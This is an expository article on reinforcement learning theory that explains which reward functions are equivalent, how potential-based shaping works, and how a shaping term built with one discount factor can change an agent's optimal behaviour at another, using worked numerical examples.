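# How the discount factor determines which reward functions are equivalent

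## What makes two reward functions equivalent, and where does the discount enter?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the agent might do in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that makes the total large. Two reward functions are equivalent if the same behaviour is best under both. For example, doubling every number doesn't change which behaviour is best. Knowing which reward functions are equivalent helps a programmer add hints to a reward without changing which behaviour is best. It also matters in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), where a researcher tries to infer an agent's reward by watching its behaviour and cannot tell equivalent rewards apart.

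Most such problems also include a discount factor, written γ, a number from 0 up to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The set of rewards equivalent to a given one depends on γ, so a change to the reward that leaves the agent's behaviour the same at one discount can alter it at another.

### The model, with one piece of fruit

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s′) and a discount γ. Here s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state.

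A policy π is a rule that gives, in each state, a probability for each action. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on, and the return of the trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Where the agent ends up may depend on chance, so a policy's score is its expected return, J(π). The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under π. It satisfies the recursive Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

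Suppose a grower has one unripe fruit. She can pick it now for a reward of 1, wait one step for it to ripen and then pick it for a reward of 2, or abandon it and get nothing. There are three states (Unripe, Ripe and Done) and three actions (pick, wait and abandon). In Ripe, every action has the same effect as picking. In Done, nothing further happens and every reward is 0.

With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the grower should wait. With γ = 0.4, waiting is worth only 0.8, so the grower should pick now. The best choice changes at γ = 0.5. The rewards are the same throughout, so a reward function does not determine behaviour without a discount factor.

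### Same best policies, or same ranking

There are two common standards for equivalence. Under the looser one, two reward functions are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. The stricter one requires the same policy ordering, meaning that ranking all policies by expected return gives the same order under both reward functions.

In the fruit example at γ = 0.9, suppose picking now brings 0.2 instead of 1 and abandoning brings 0.5 instead of 0. Waiting is still best, at 1.8, so the optimal policy is unchanged, but picking now no longer beats abandoning. The two reward functions therefore pass the looser test, which compares only optimal policies, and fail the stricter one, which compares the whole ordering of policies. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such pairs exist in every environment except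 those with one state and two actions.

The stricter standard matters whenever the agent falls short of the optimum, as most learning agents do. If the grower cannot wait, the two rewards favor opposite choices.

The looser standard uses Skalse and Abate's definition of an optimal policy, which must choose an optimal action in every state. A policy can therefore reach the maximum expected return and still not count as optimal if it would choose a suboptimal action in a state it never visits.

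### Potential shaping

The best-known harmless change to a reward function came from a practical problem. Agents learn slowly when rewards are rare or arrive late, so programmers have long added extra rewards as hints. These hints can backfire because the agent may find a way to collect them without reaching its goal. For example, if a robot gets one point each time it enters the room next to its goal, its best strategy may be to step in and out of that room forever.

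Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that cannot backfire in this way, and they traced some well-known "bugs" of reward shaping to hints that lack the form. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state, and adds to the reward of each step the term

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses reward when it leaves, so a robot that steps out of the room loses what it gained by stepping in. More than 25 years later, this result is still the field's baseline. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) treats it as the established guarantee for shaping with a fixed potential, then examines how much of it still holds when the shaping rewards change during training.

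The proof takes a few lines. Over T steps the discounted shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))].

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The second contributes +γ²Φ(s₂) and the third −γ²Φ(s₂). Every intermediate potential appears twice with opposite signs, and what survives is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

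If the process never ends, γ is less than 1, and Φ is bounded (as it must be with finitely many states), then γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows and the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore changes the return of every trajectory from a given start by the same amount. Because the agent does not choose its starting state, the expected return of every policy drops by the average of Φ over starting states, so the ranking of policies does not change.

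For the fruit, take Φ(Unripe) = 3, Φ(Ripe) = 10, Φ(Done) = 0 and γ = 0.9.

| Plan | Original rewards | Return | Shaped rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then pick | 0, then 2 | 1.8 | 6, then −8 | −1.2 |
| Pick now | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Abandon | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

The shaped rewards look very different from the original ones, since waiting now brings a large immediate gain and picking the ripe fruit brings a heavy loss. Yet every return has fallen by exactly 3, the potential of the starting state.

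In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) make precise the analogy with physics suggested by the word "potential". The energy needed to move a weight against gravity depends only on where the path starts and ends. For paths of a fixed length, the same is true of the shaping part of a return.

Skalse and Abate show that the converse also holds. If the returns of two reward functions R₁ and R₂ differ by the same constant on all trajectories from some state, including trajectories the environment never produces, then R₁ and R₂ differ by potential shaping. To construct the potential, they show that the difference between the returns is also constant for each other starting state, and they set Φ(s) to the R₁-return minus the R₂-return from s.

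### Episodes that end

The leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) vanished above because the process never stopped. Many tasks do stop, and in those the term stays in the total. It depends on when the episode ends and in which state, and the agent's policy influences both.

In the fruit example with γ = 0.9, suppose the potential is 10 at Done and 0 elsewhere, and we stop counting rewards on arrival at Done. Picking now yields 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Waiting yields 2 + 9 = 11 one step later, which is worth 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 at the start. The shaping has reversed the grower's choice, even though it uses the correct discount. Both plans receive the same shaping bonus on reaching Done, but she gets it one step sooner if she picks now.

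Setting Φ to zero at every terminal state fixes this, because the leftover term is then zero for every T. A designer can skip this condition only when the leftover term is the same for every policy, for example when all episodes end in the same state after the same number of steps.

The proof for processes that never end needs no such condition because, as Jenner and colleagues point out, a terminal state can be treated as a state that leads back to itself forever. If the agent keeps receiving shaping terms there, each step in Done adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the discounted sum of these terms cancels the bonus exactly. A program that halts at the end of an episode never adds them, so the bonus remains.

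A fixed time limit makes the condition stricter. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow problems with a finite number of steps and state that scaling and potential shaping never change the optimal policy. With a time limit, the claim about shaping holds only if the potential is zero at final states. If any state can be the last one, a potential that depends only on the state must be zero everywhere, which rules out shaping. Shaping is still possible if the potential also depends on the time step and is zero at the final step, an extension that Jenner and colleagues credit to Devlin and Kudenko (2012).

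### Nothing else preserves the ordering

Three changes to a reward function preserve its ordering of policies in a fixed environment at a fixed discount. One is potential shaping, and another is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive constant.

The remaining change is successor redistribution, which shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose frost destroys the waiting fruit with probability 1/4. The designer can then subtract 1 from the grower's reward if the fruit ripens and add 3 if frost strikes. The average change is ¾ × (−1) + ¼ × 3 = 0, so expected returns stay the same. Redistribution also permits any change to the reward of a transition that never happens.

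Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions have the same policy ordering if and only if some combination of potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. Their theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a discount γ strictly between 0 and 1, an environment in which every state is reachable, and the same transition probabilities and γ for both rewards.

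A count of dimensions shows why the list stops there. For a given policy, let η(s, a) be the total discounted probability of being in state s and taking action a, summed over all time steps. Expected return is then a weighted sum: multiply each η(s, a) by the average reward of that state and action, and add up. The numbers η cannot take arbitrary values, since an agent can act in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there. For each state s,

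For each state s, Σₐ η(s, a) equals the probability of starting in s plus γ times the total discounted probability of taking an action that leads to s.

That is one equation per state, so with |S| states and |A| actions, the possible η fill a convex region of |S||A| − |S| dimensions, provided every state is reachable. An unreachable state would lower the dimension further. Expected return is a linear function on this region, and two linear functions that rank all its points the same way can differ only by a positive factor and by a function that is constant across the region.

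The positive factor is scaling, and the constant functions come from the equations. Multiplying the equation for each state s by a number Φ(s), adding the equations together and rearranging shows that the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) has the same expected total under every policy. The functions that the equations make constant are therefore exactly the potential shaping terms. Successor redistribution covers the differences that disappear when the reward is averaged over next states. The starting distribution affects only the size of the constant, which agrees with Skalse and Abate's remark that if two rewards order policies alike for one starting distribution, they do so for all.

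For the looser standard the permitted changes are far wider. By a companion theorem of Skalse and Abate, R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ exactly when there is some function ψ on states for which

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

in every state and for every action, with equality for the actions that were optimal under R₁ and for no others. The function ψ plays the part of a new optimal value function. One may pick it freely, make the good actions attain it and push the bad ones anywhere below it. In the original fruit example this means that the reward for abandoning could be anything under 1.8. The discount is again part of the formula.

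### When the environment is unknown

Ng and colleagues made a stronger claim about potential-based reward changes. They held that, apart from positive linear transformations, a change that does not come from a potential may lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the MDP. Taken out of context, this would contradict successor redistribution and, even more directly, the freedom to change the reward for abandoned fruit.

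The payments for frost and ripening balance only if frost has probability 1/4. If the true probability is 1/2, the grower collects an average bonus of 1 for waiting, which may change her decision. A designer therefore needs to know the chance of frost to use these payments. Potential shaping preserves optimal policies in every environment with the same states and the same discount, because the telescoping sum contains no probabilities. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterised the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies when the task is fixed.

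A designer may know only part of how an environment works, for example that a robot moves on a grid one square at a time, but not where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues show that potential shaping often remains the only safe additive change in such cases. They describe partial knowledge as a list of transitions that might be possible, and they require the added reward to be safe for every base reward and every environment consistent with the list. Their condition is that whenever two different states might follow the current one, two different actions might lead to them, so that in some consistent environment the agent controls which of the two it reaches. The original result required every transition to be possible, including jumps from one corner of the grid to the other.

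### One flat class for each discount

In the fruit example, a reward that depends only on state and action is a list of nine numbers, one for each of three actions in each of three states. It can be treated as a point in nine-dimensional space. Potential shaping moves this point along three directions, one per state, because the designer freely chooses one number Φ(s) for each state. The equivalent rewards that shaping can reach form a flat subspace through the original reward.

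Raising the potential of Ripe by one unit raises the reward for waiting by γ and lowers all three rewards in Ripe by 1. Raising all three potentials by one unit lowers every reward by 1 − γ. Adding a constant to every reward is therefore already a case of potential shaping in an endless process, so the list of harmless changes has no separate entry for it. In a task that stops, raising every potential would break the rule about terminal states.

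Multiplying the reward by positive constants moves the flat subspace along a ray. Unless the reward ranks all policies equal, this adds one dimension, and the whole class fills half of a four-dimensional space.

If rewards may also depend on the next state, the list grows to 27 numbers. By Skalse and Abate's general formulas, successor redistribution covers 18 dimensions, shaping covers 3, and the two overlap only at zero. That leaves six dimensions in which changing the reward can affect the ranking, and scaling accounts for one of them.

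Of the three harmless changes, only shaping has γ in its definition. At γ = 0.9, the shaping direction for Ripe adds 0.9 to the reward for waiting for every 1 it subtracts from the reward for picking the ripe fruit. At γ = 0.5, it adds only 0.5. The two discounts therefore give flat subspaces that pass through the same reward function and have the same dimension but lie at different angles, so a shaping term built with one discount generally takes the reward out of its equivalence class at the other.

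## Why does a shaping term built with one discount change behaviour under another?

Potential shaping adds a state's potential to the agent's reward when it enters the state and subtracts the same potential when it leaves. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers the same intuition. The subtraction comes one step later, so a discounting agent weighs it only γ times as much. The factor γ in γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) makes up for this by scaling down the addition in the same proportion. If the designer's discount differs from the agent's, the addition and subtraction no longer cancel.

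### The residual

Let γ₁ be the discount that the designer writes into the shaping term, and γ₂ the discount with which the agent adds up its rewards. Adding and subtracting γ₂Φ(s′) gives

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′).

The bracket is a correct shaping term for this agent, so it does not change the agent's optimal behaviour. The other part, the residual (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′), adds a reward on every step proportional to the potential of the state the agent reaches.

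To see what the residual adds up to, follow the potential of s₁ along a trajectory. It appears as +γ₁Φ(s₁) in the first step and as −γ₂Φ(s₁) in the second, which leaves (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s₁). The potential of s₂ leaves γ₂(γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s₂), and so on. In a process that never ends, with a bounded potential and γ₂ below 1, the shaping term adds

−Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂) [Φ(s₁) + γ₂Φ(s₂) + γ₂²Φ(s₃) + …]

to the return. Every policy gets the same −Φ(s₀) from a given start. The sum in square brackets depends on which states the agent visits and how soon, and the policy decides that.

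Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) restates the original shaping theorem's result that a term built with the agent's own discount lowers the Q-value of every action in s by Φ(s), so the best action stays the same. If the term is built with γ₁ but the agent discounts with γ₂, each Q-value also changes by (γ₁ − γ₂) times the expected discounted sum of the potentials of later states, which differs from one action to another.

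Setting the potential to zero at terminal states does not remove the residual, which comes from the nonterminal states. The potential must be nonzero somewhere among them for the shaping to give any guidance.

### A choice that flips

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, illustrate the effect with three states. From s₀ the agent can go straight to the final state s₂, or visit s₁ first. They leave the rewards general, but suppose the direct route gives a reward of 1, while the detour gives 0 for reaching s₁ and 1.2 for then reaching s₂. The detour's discounted return is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 at a discount of 0.9 and 1.14 at 0.95, so it is better at both.

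Now shape the reward with γ₁ = 0.9, a potential of x at s₁ and zero elsewhere. The step into s₁ gains 0.9x and the step out of it loses x. An agent with a discount of 0.9 values the detour at

0.9x + 0.9 × (1.2 − x) = 1.08,

as before. An agent with a discount of 0.95 values it at

0.9x + 0.95 × (1.2 − x) = 1.14 − 0.05x.

Once x exceeds 2.8, this falls below 1 and the agent goes straight to the end. The term −0.05x is the residual, (0.9 − 0.95) × x.

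The flip can go the other way too. At a discount of 0.8 the unshaped detour is worth only 0.96, so the direct route is better, but the residual is now +0.1x and the agent takes the detour as soon as x exceeds 0.4. With x = 4, the shaping reverses the choice on both sides of the discount it was built for:

| Agent's discount | Direct route | Detour, original reward | Detour, shaped with γ₁ = 0.9 and x = 4 |
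|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.96 | 1.36 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.14 | 0.94 |

If the mismatch is smaller, the potential has to be larger to change the choice. If the agent's discount is 0.901, the detour is worth 1.0812 − 0.001x, and the choice flips when x passes 81.2. Skalse and Abate make the general point that some x reverses the choice whenever the two discounts differ. They also prove that a reward can always be distorted this way if the agent's actions have any influence on which state comes next, and they use this result to show how fragile reward inference is when the assumed discount is wrong. Without this influence, every policy would pass through the same states with the same probabilities and collect the same residual.

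### Which way the residual pushes

An agent that stays in a state with potential Φ receives γ₁Φ − Φ on each step, so it loses (1 − γ₁)Φ per step. This loss is the interest on the loan. An agent with discount γ₂ is indifferent to the loan if the interest is (1 − γ₂)Φ per step.

Suppose the shaping term is built with discount γ₁ and the agent uses discount γ₂. If γ₁ is larger than γ₂, each visit to a state adds a net reward that increases with the state's potential, so the agent gains by moving to states of high potential and lingering there. If γ₁ is smaller than γ₂, the net reward decreases with potential, so the agent avoids those states or leaves them early.

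The robot with a bonus for entering the room next to its goal is an example of the lingering. The room has a potential of 1, and everywhere else, including the goal, has a potential of 0. If the programmer leaves the discount out of the shaping term (γ₁ = 1) while the robot learns with γ₂ = 0.95, the robot gets +1 for entering the room, −1 for leaving it and 0 for staying. The shaping then adds a discounted total of 0 if the robot never enters, 1 − 0.95 + 0.95² − … ≈ 0.51 if it steps in and out forever, and 1 if it enters and stays. With the correct term (γ₁ = 0.95), all three totals would be 0.

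Leaving out the discount therefore brings back a milder form of the old exploit, in which the robot does best by staying in the room. Leaving for the goal lowers its return by 1, so a goal worth less than 1 is no longer worth reaching.

Bahrpeyma points out that individual steps of a loop can bring positive shaping rewards even under correct shaping. The agent gains nothing by looping only because the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same total on every path from a given state, and these totals are no longer equal under a different discount.

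Many designers use minus the distance to the goal as the potential, so the goal has the highest potential, zero. If γ₁ is larger than γ₂, the residual penalises every step in proportion to the remaining distance, and the agent hurries. If γ₁ is smaller, the residual rewards the agent for being far away.

Suppose an agent stands ten steps from the goal. It can stand still forever or walk straight there. The table gives the discounted total of the shaping rewards alone:

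| γ₁ (shaping term) | γ₂ (agent) | Stand still forever | Walk to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 1 | 6.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 100 | 13.9 |

In the last row, standing still earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 on every step, which an agent with a discount of 0.99 values at 100 in total. The reward for reaching the goal would have to exceed about 94 for walking there to be the better plan. A programmer could cause this by raising the agent's discount to make it plan further ahead and forgetting to update the separate copy in the shaping code.

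The effect in the middle row distorts the agent's other choices, even though the programmer wanted the agent to reach the goal. An agent that hurries may skip something worth collecting on the way, or prefer a short risky route to a longer safe one.

The mismatch has a further effect when episodes end, because the terminal potential is fixed at zero. Take a potential of 50 in every state except the terminal one. It favours no non-terminal state over another, and with matched discounts it lowers every return by 50. With γ₁ = 1, the shaping term is zero until the last step, when it is −50. This gives an agent with γ₂ below 1 an incentive to postpone the end, even if the task rewards finishing.

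### How much mismatch a decision can absorb

The identity also limits the damage. Compare two policies from the same start. The term −Φ(s₀) cancels between them, so the shaping changes the difference between their returns only through the residual. On any given step, the expected potential under one policy can exceed that under the other by at most the range of Φ, which is its largest value minus its smallest. Discounting the steps by γ₂ and adding them up gives a factor 1 + γ₂ + γ₂² + … = 1/(1 − γ₂). The gap in return between the two policies therefore changes by at most

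|γ₁ − γ₂| × (range of Φ) / (1 − γ₂).

For an episode that ends, the range has to include the zero at the terminal states.

If one policy beats another by more than this amount under the original reward, the mismatched shaping cannot reverse their order. An agent that perfectly optimises the wrongly shaped reward therefore loses at most this much return, measured by the original reward at its own discount.

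In the three-state example at γ₂ = 0.95, the bound is 0.05x/0.05 = x. The detour is ahead by 0.14, so the bound guarantees that the agent's choice won't change only while x is below 0.14. The choice actually changes at x = 2.8, twenty times that value. At x = 3, the bound guarantees that the detour stays ahead only if γ₁ is within about 0.0023 of the agent's 0.95, but any γ₁ above about 0.903 keeps it ahead.

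The bound is so loose here because it covers the case where one policy stays forever in the state with the highest potential and another stays forever in the state with the lowest. The two routes in the example differ for only one step, after which both have reached the end. If two policies can be in different states on only the first n steps, the factor 1/(1 − γ₂) shrinks to (1 − γ₂ⁿ)/(1 − γ₂). For n = 1 this factor is 1, so the bound becomes 0.05x and gives the exact threshold of 2.8.

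Without such knowledge, no smaller bound holds in general, because some environments reach this one. The robot that enters the room and stays gains 1 relative to the robot that stays outside, which equals the bound for that case, 0.05 × 1/0.05 = 1. The agent that stood still ten steps from its goal comes close to its bound. If ten is the greatest possible distance, that bound is 0.09 × 10/0.01 = 90, and the mismatch shifted the comparison between standing and walking by 86.1.

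If the shaping term has no discount (γ₁ = 1), |γ₁ − γ₂| equals 1 − γ₂ and the bound is the range of Φ, whatever the agent's discount. The residual on each step is ten times smaller for an agent with γ₂ = 0.99 than for one with γ₂ = 0.9, but the first agent adds it up over a horizon ten times as long. Bringing γ₂ closer to 1 reduces the effect of the missing discount only when the policies differ for a limited time.

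### What happens in training

The theory concerns the best policy for a given reward, which a learning agent may never find. Experiments could show whether the residual matters in practice, but the few that train with mismatched discounts were not designed to measure its effect.

In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) trained up to eight agents in a simulated factory, where each agent carries an item between machines on a five-by-five grid. Their rewards were differences of a potential with γ₁ = 1, while the learning algorithms used γ₂ = 0.95 in three of four scenarios. In the fourth, they set both discounts to 1 and moved the agents to a state of zero potential at the end of each episode, to meet the theorem's conditions. They acknowledge that the guarantee requires equal discounts, but conclude from the fourth scenario that the practical impact is "negligible (at least in our case)".

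That comparison is weak evidence because none of the four scenarios trained the same agents on the same task with both settings. The fourth scenario had six agents where the others had four or eight, added emergency signals during which the agents had to freeze, and treated the end of the episode differently. Any effect of the discount therefore can't be separated from the effects of these other changes.

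Ritz and colleagues dropped the ordinary task reward and put the whole specification into the potential: plus 1 for each finished task, minus 0.1 for each step, and various penalties. By the residual identity, correct shaping would then give every policy the same return, −Φ(s₀), so the agents would have no reason to prefer one behaviour over another.

In the first three scenarios, the discount mismatch gave the agents their reason to finish tasks. Finishing a task permanently raises the potential by 1, so the residual adds 0.05 to the reward on every later step. If the steps continue forever, these additions have a discounted sum of 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1, which is the point the agent appears to earn by finishing the task. If the episode stops early, the potential left at the end makes up the difference. The agents were therefore mostly learning to maximise the residual.

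By the same reasoning, the agents in the fourth scenario should have been indifferent, because the final step to zero potential cancels everything they earned. If they learned useful behaviour anyway, it was probably because their value estimates did not fully reflect that deduction.

A shaping term with the wrong discount can change which policy is optimal, and a better algorithm would then follow the wrong policy more closely. Ritz and colleagues also argue that losing the guarantee matters little, since no proof shows that deep Q-networks (neural networks that estimate Q-values) find the optimal policy anyway, but an algorithm's failure to find the optimal policy is a separate problem from a change in which policy is optimal.

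Koprulu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis*, deliberately used different discounts for shaping and training. Their agents had to reach distant goals, for example by pushing a puck across a table, and received the task reward only on arrival. They used earlier practice data and a few expert demonstrations to build a potential that estimated how close each state was to success. The shaping term kept the task's discount γ, while the agent trained with a smaller one that rose in stages from 0 to γ.

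The residual is the reason this should help. An agent with a discount of 0 looks only one step ahead. The residual is then γΦ(s′), so in most states the agent moves wherever the potential is highest, which is useful early in training because its estimates of future reward are still poor. As the agent's discount rises, the residual shrinks. It vanishes when the two discounts meet, so the optimal policy is again that of the original task. Koprulu and colleagues warn that keeping the discount small would make final performance depend on the quality of the data used to build the potential. They report that the schedule sped up learning "by a substantial margin", but that result is for a temporary mismatch and doesn't show how much harm a permanent one would do.

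*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies shaping rewards that a large language model writes. These rewards do not enforce the discount correction and may include other components, such as penalties for stagnation, so the paper claims no guarantee that they preserve the best policy. A positive residual is a bonus repeated on every step, and the paper warns that such bonuses can favour longer trajectories or delay the end of an episode.

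No published experiment through 2026 appears to hold a task and a potential fixed, train agents with matched and mismatched shaping discounts, and report how often the final policies differ. Learning curves alone would not show whether a mismatch changes the final policy, because shaping affects learning speed even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 finding by Müller and Kudenko that adding a constant to the potential measurably improves shaping in deep reinforcement learning, although the constant makes no difference in the idealised theory. A mismatched agent could therefore learn faster or slower for reasons unrelated to the residual.

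A cleaner test would use a task whose best policies are known at both discounts and raise the potential step by step until the agent's final choice changes. In the three-state example with discounts of 0.9 and 0.95, the theory predicts a switch at x = 2.8. If the agent switched at a much lower or higher x, the difference would show how much the learning algorithm adds to the effect of the residual.

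## Which reward changes are harmless at every discount?

Positive scaling and successor redistribution are harmless at every discount, since neither involves γ. Shaping terms are harder to classify, because a term built for one discount usually leaves a residual at another.

Which reward changes are harmless depends on the standard of equivalence. In the fruit example, abandoning the unripe fruit is never the grower's best choice at any discount, so a designer can lower the reward for abandoning it without changing her best policy. Far fewer changes preserve the ordering of all policies.

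### Adding a constant

In an endless process, adding the same number c to every reward is potential shaping with the constant potential Φ = −c/(1 − γ), because

γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = c.

Adding a constant c to every reward raises the return of every policy by c/(1 − γ). The potential that produces this change depends on the discount. For c = 1, it is −10 at γ = 0.9 and −2 at γ = 0.5.

If an episode stops after n steps, the constant adds c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) instead, and the agent may be able to influence n. In the fruit example at γ = 0.9, if rewards stop on arrival at Done and every reward is reduced by 1, picking now brings 1 − 1 = 0 and waiting brings −1 + 0.9 × (2 − 1) = −0.1, so the grower picks the unripe fruit. If she kept losing 1 per step in Done forever, every plan's return would fall by 10 and waiting would still be best. A penalty of 1 per step can make an agent hurry to its goal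 only because reaching the goal ends the penalties.

According to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), adding a constant to the reward is safe if all possible trajectories from each state have the same length. Endless tasks and tasks with a fixed number of steps meet this condition, but tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal usually do not.

When researchers learn a reward function from people's comparisons of short, equally long clips of behaviour, adding a constant to the reward doesn't change how well it fits the comparisons, but it may determine whether the agent tries to finish the task. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests following each finished episode with endless steps whose reward is fixed at zero, which gives the learned rewards a reference point.

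### What two discounts have in common

Averaging over next states doesn't affect the ordering, so a reward change can be written as F(s, a). Suppose F is a shaping term at γ₁ with potential Φ₁, and also at γ₂ with potential Φ₂. Then for every state and action

F(s, a) = γ₁E[Φ₁(s′)] − Φ₁(s) = γ₂E[Φ₂(s′)] − Φ₂(s),

where E averages over the states s′ that may follow s and a. Rearranging gives

E[γ₁Φ₁(s′) − γ₂Φ₂(s′)] = Φ₁(s) − Φ₂(s).

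The right-hand side does not depend on the action, so the expected next value of g = γ₁Φ₁ − γ₂Φ₂ must be the same whichever action the agent takes.

Constant functions always have this property. If they are the only ones that do, g equals some constant k in every state, and the equation above becomes Φ₁ − Φ₂ = k. Solving for Φ₁ gives k(1 − γ₂)/(γ₁ − γ₂), which is also constant, so F is a constant shift.

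The argument also runs backwards. Take any g whose expected next value does not depend on the action, and call that expected value h(s). The potentials

Φ₁ = (g − γ₂h)/(γ₁ − γ₂) and Φ₂ = (g − γ₁h)/(γ₁ − γ₂)

then produce the same F at their respective discounts. If g is not constant, F isn't either, because only a constant potential can produce a constant shift. Each nonconstant g therefore yields a further change that is harmless at both discounts.

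Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express the test as a calculation. Let T_a be the matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The calculation subtracts the matrix of every other action from that of one chosen action and stacks the differences. Constant functions are the only functions of the state whose expected next value is the same under every action if and only if the stack has rank |S| − 1, where the rank is the number of linearly independent rows and |S| is the number of states. This condition does not involve the discounts, so the result is the same for any two different discounts.

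### A three-state check

Rolland and colleagues also give an environment with three states and two actions that fails the test. Each triple lists the probabilities of moving to states 1, 2 and 3.

| From | Action 1 | Action 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, −0.2, 0 |
| State 2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | −0.4, 0.4, 0 |
| State 3 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | −0.4, 0.4, 0 |

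Every row of differences is a multiple of (1, −1, 0), so the rank is 1, but the condition requires 2. The rank is too low because both actions lead to state 3 with the same probability (the last entry of each triple), so a function that is nonzero only in state 3 has the same expected next value under both.

Let g be 8 in state 3 and 0 elsewhere, with γ₁ = 0.9 and γ₂ = 0.5. The formulas give Φ₁ = (−3, −2, 15) and Φ₂ = (−5.4, −3.6, 11), and both potentials lead to the same reward change:

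| State | F for action 1 | F for action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.34 | 5.52 |
| 2 | 2.99 | 2.63 |
| 3 | −9.15 | −9.51 |

For example, for state 1 and action 1, the expected next potential is 2.6 under Φ₁ and −0.12 under Φ₂. Both 0.9 × 2.6 + 3 and 0.5 × (−0.12) + 5.4 equal 5.34.

When the reward is zero everywhere, all policies tie. Adding F preserves the tie at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, but at γ = 0.7 the agent does best by taking action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in the other two states. F is harmless only at the solutions of γ² − 1.4γ + 0.45 = 0, which are 0.9 and 0.5. A change can therefore be harmless at two discounts without being harmless at every discount.

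The agent's action cannot affect its chance of being in state 3 one step later, but it does affect the chance two steps later. From state 1, that chance is 0.34 after action 1 and 0.32 after action 2. Rolland and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if some action commutes with all the others, meaning that taking it before or after any other action gives the same probabilities of ending up in each state. In such an environment, any reward change that is harmless at two discounts is harmless at every discount.

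A small change would make the environment pass the test. If action 2 led from state 3 to the three states with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the last row of differences would be (−0.4, 0.2, 0.2). The rank would then be 2, and only constant shifts would be harmless at every discount.

### Rewards beyond the agent's influence

The three-state example suggests what it takes to be harmless at every discount. Under a given policy, F adds to the return

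E[F at step 0] + γE[F at step 1] + γ²E[F at step 2] + …

If this sum is the same for all policies at every γ between 0 and 1, each term must be too, because two power series that agree on an interval have the same coefficients. Scaling aside, a reward change is therefore harmless at every discount exactly when its expected value at each time step is the same for all policies.

Constants meet this condition, and so do rewards that depend only on the time step. The grower is in Unripe at the first step and never again, so a designer can add 5 to all three of her rewards there without affecting her decision at any discount. The same holds in any environment where the time step determines which group, or layer, of states the agent is in.

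Layers can also repeat. A robot that must move one square up, down, left or right at every step alternates between the dark and light squares of a chessboard, so it receives a bonus for dark squares on every other step whatever it does. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) uses periodic environments like this to show that a reward may be impossible to recover. It adds c to the rewards in one layer and subtracts c/γ in the next, so that the two amounts cancel after discounting. Any other amounts would also leave the robot's choices unchanged, because it cannot change when it receives them. If bumping into a wall leaves the robot where it is, it can shift its schedule by a step, and this exception no longer applies. Rolland and colleagues tested a grid of 100 squares with such walls and found that it meets the rank condition.

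Random variables that the agent's actions never influence can play the same role as time. Rolland and colleagues consider examples such as the weather, customer demand and stock prices. Adding a constant to every reward on rainy days doesn't change the agent's behavior at any discount.

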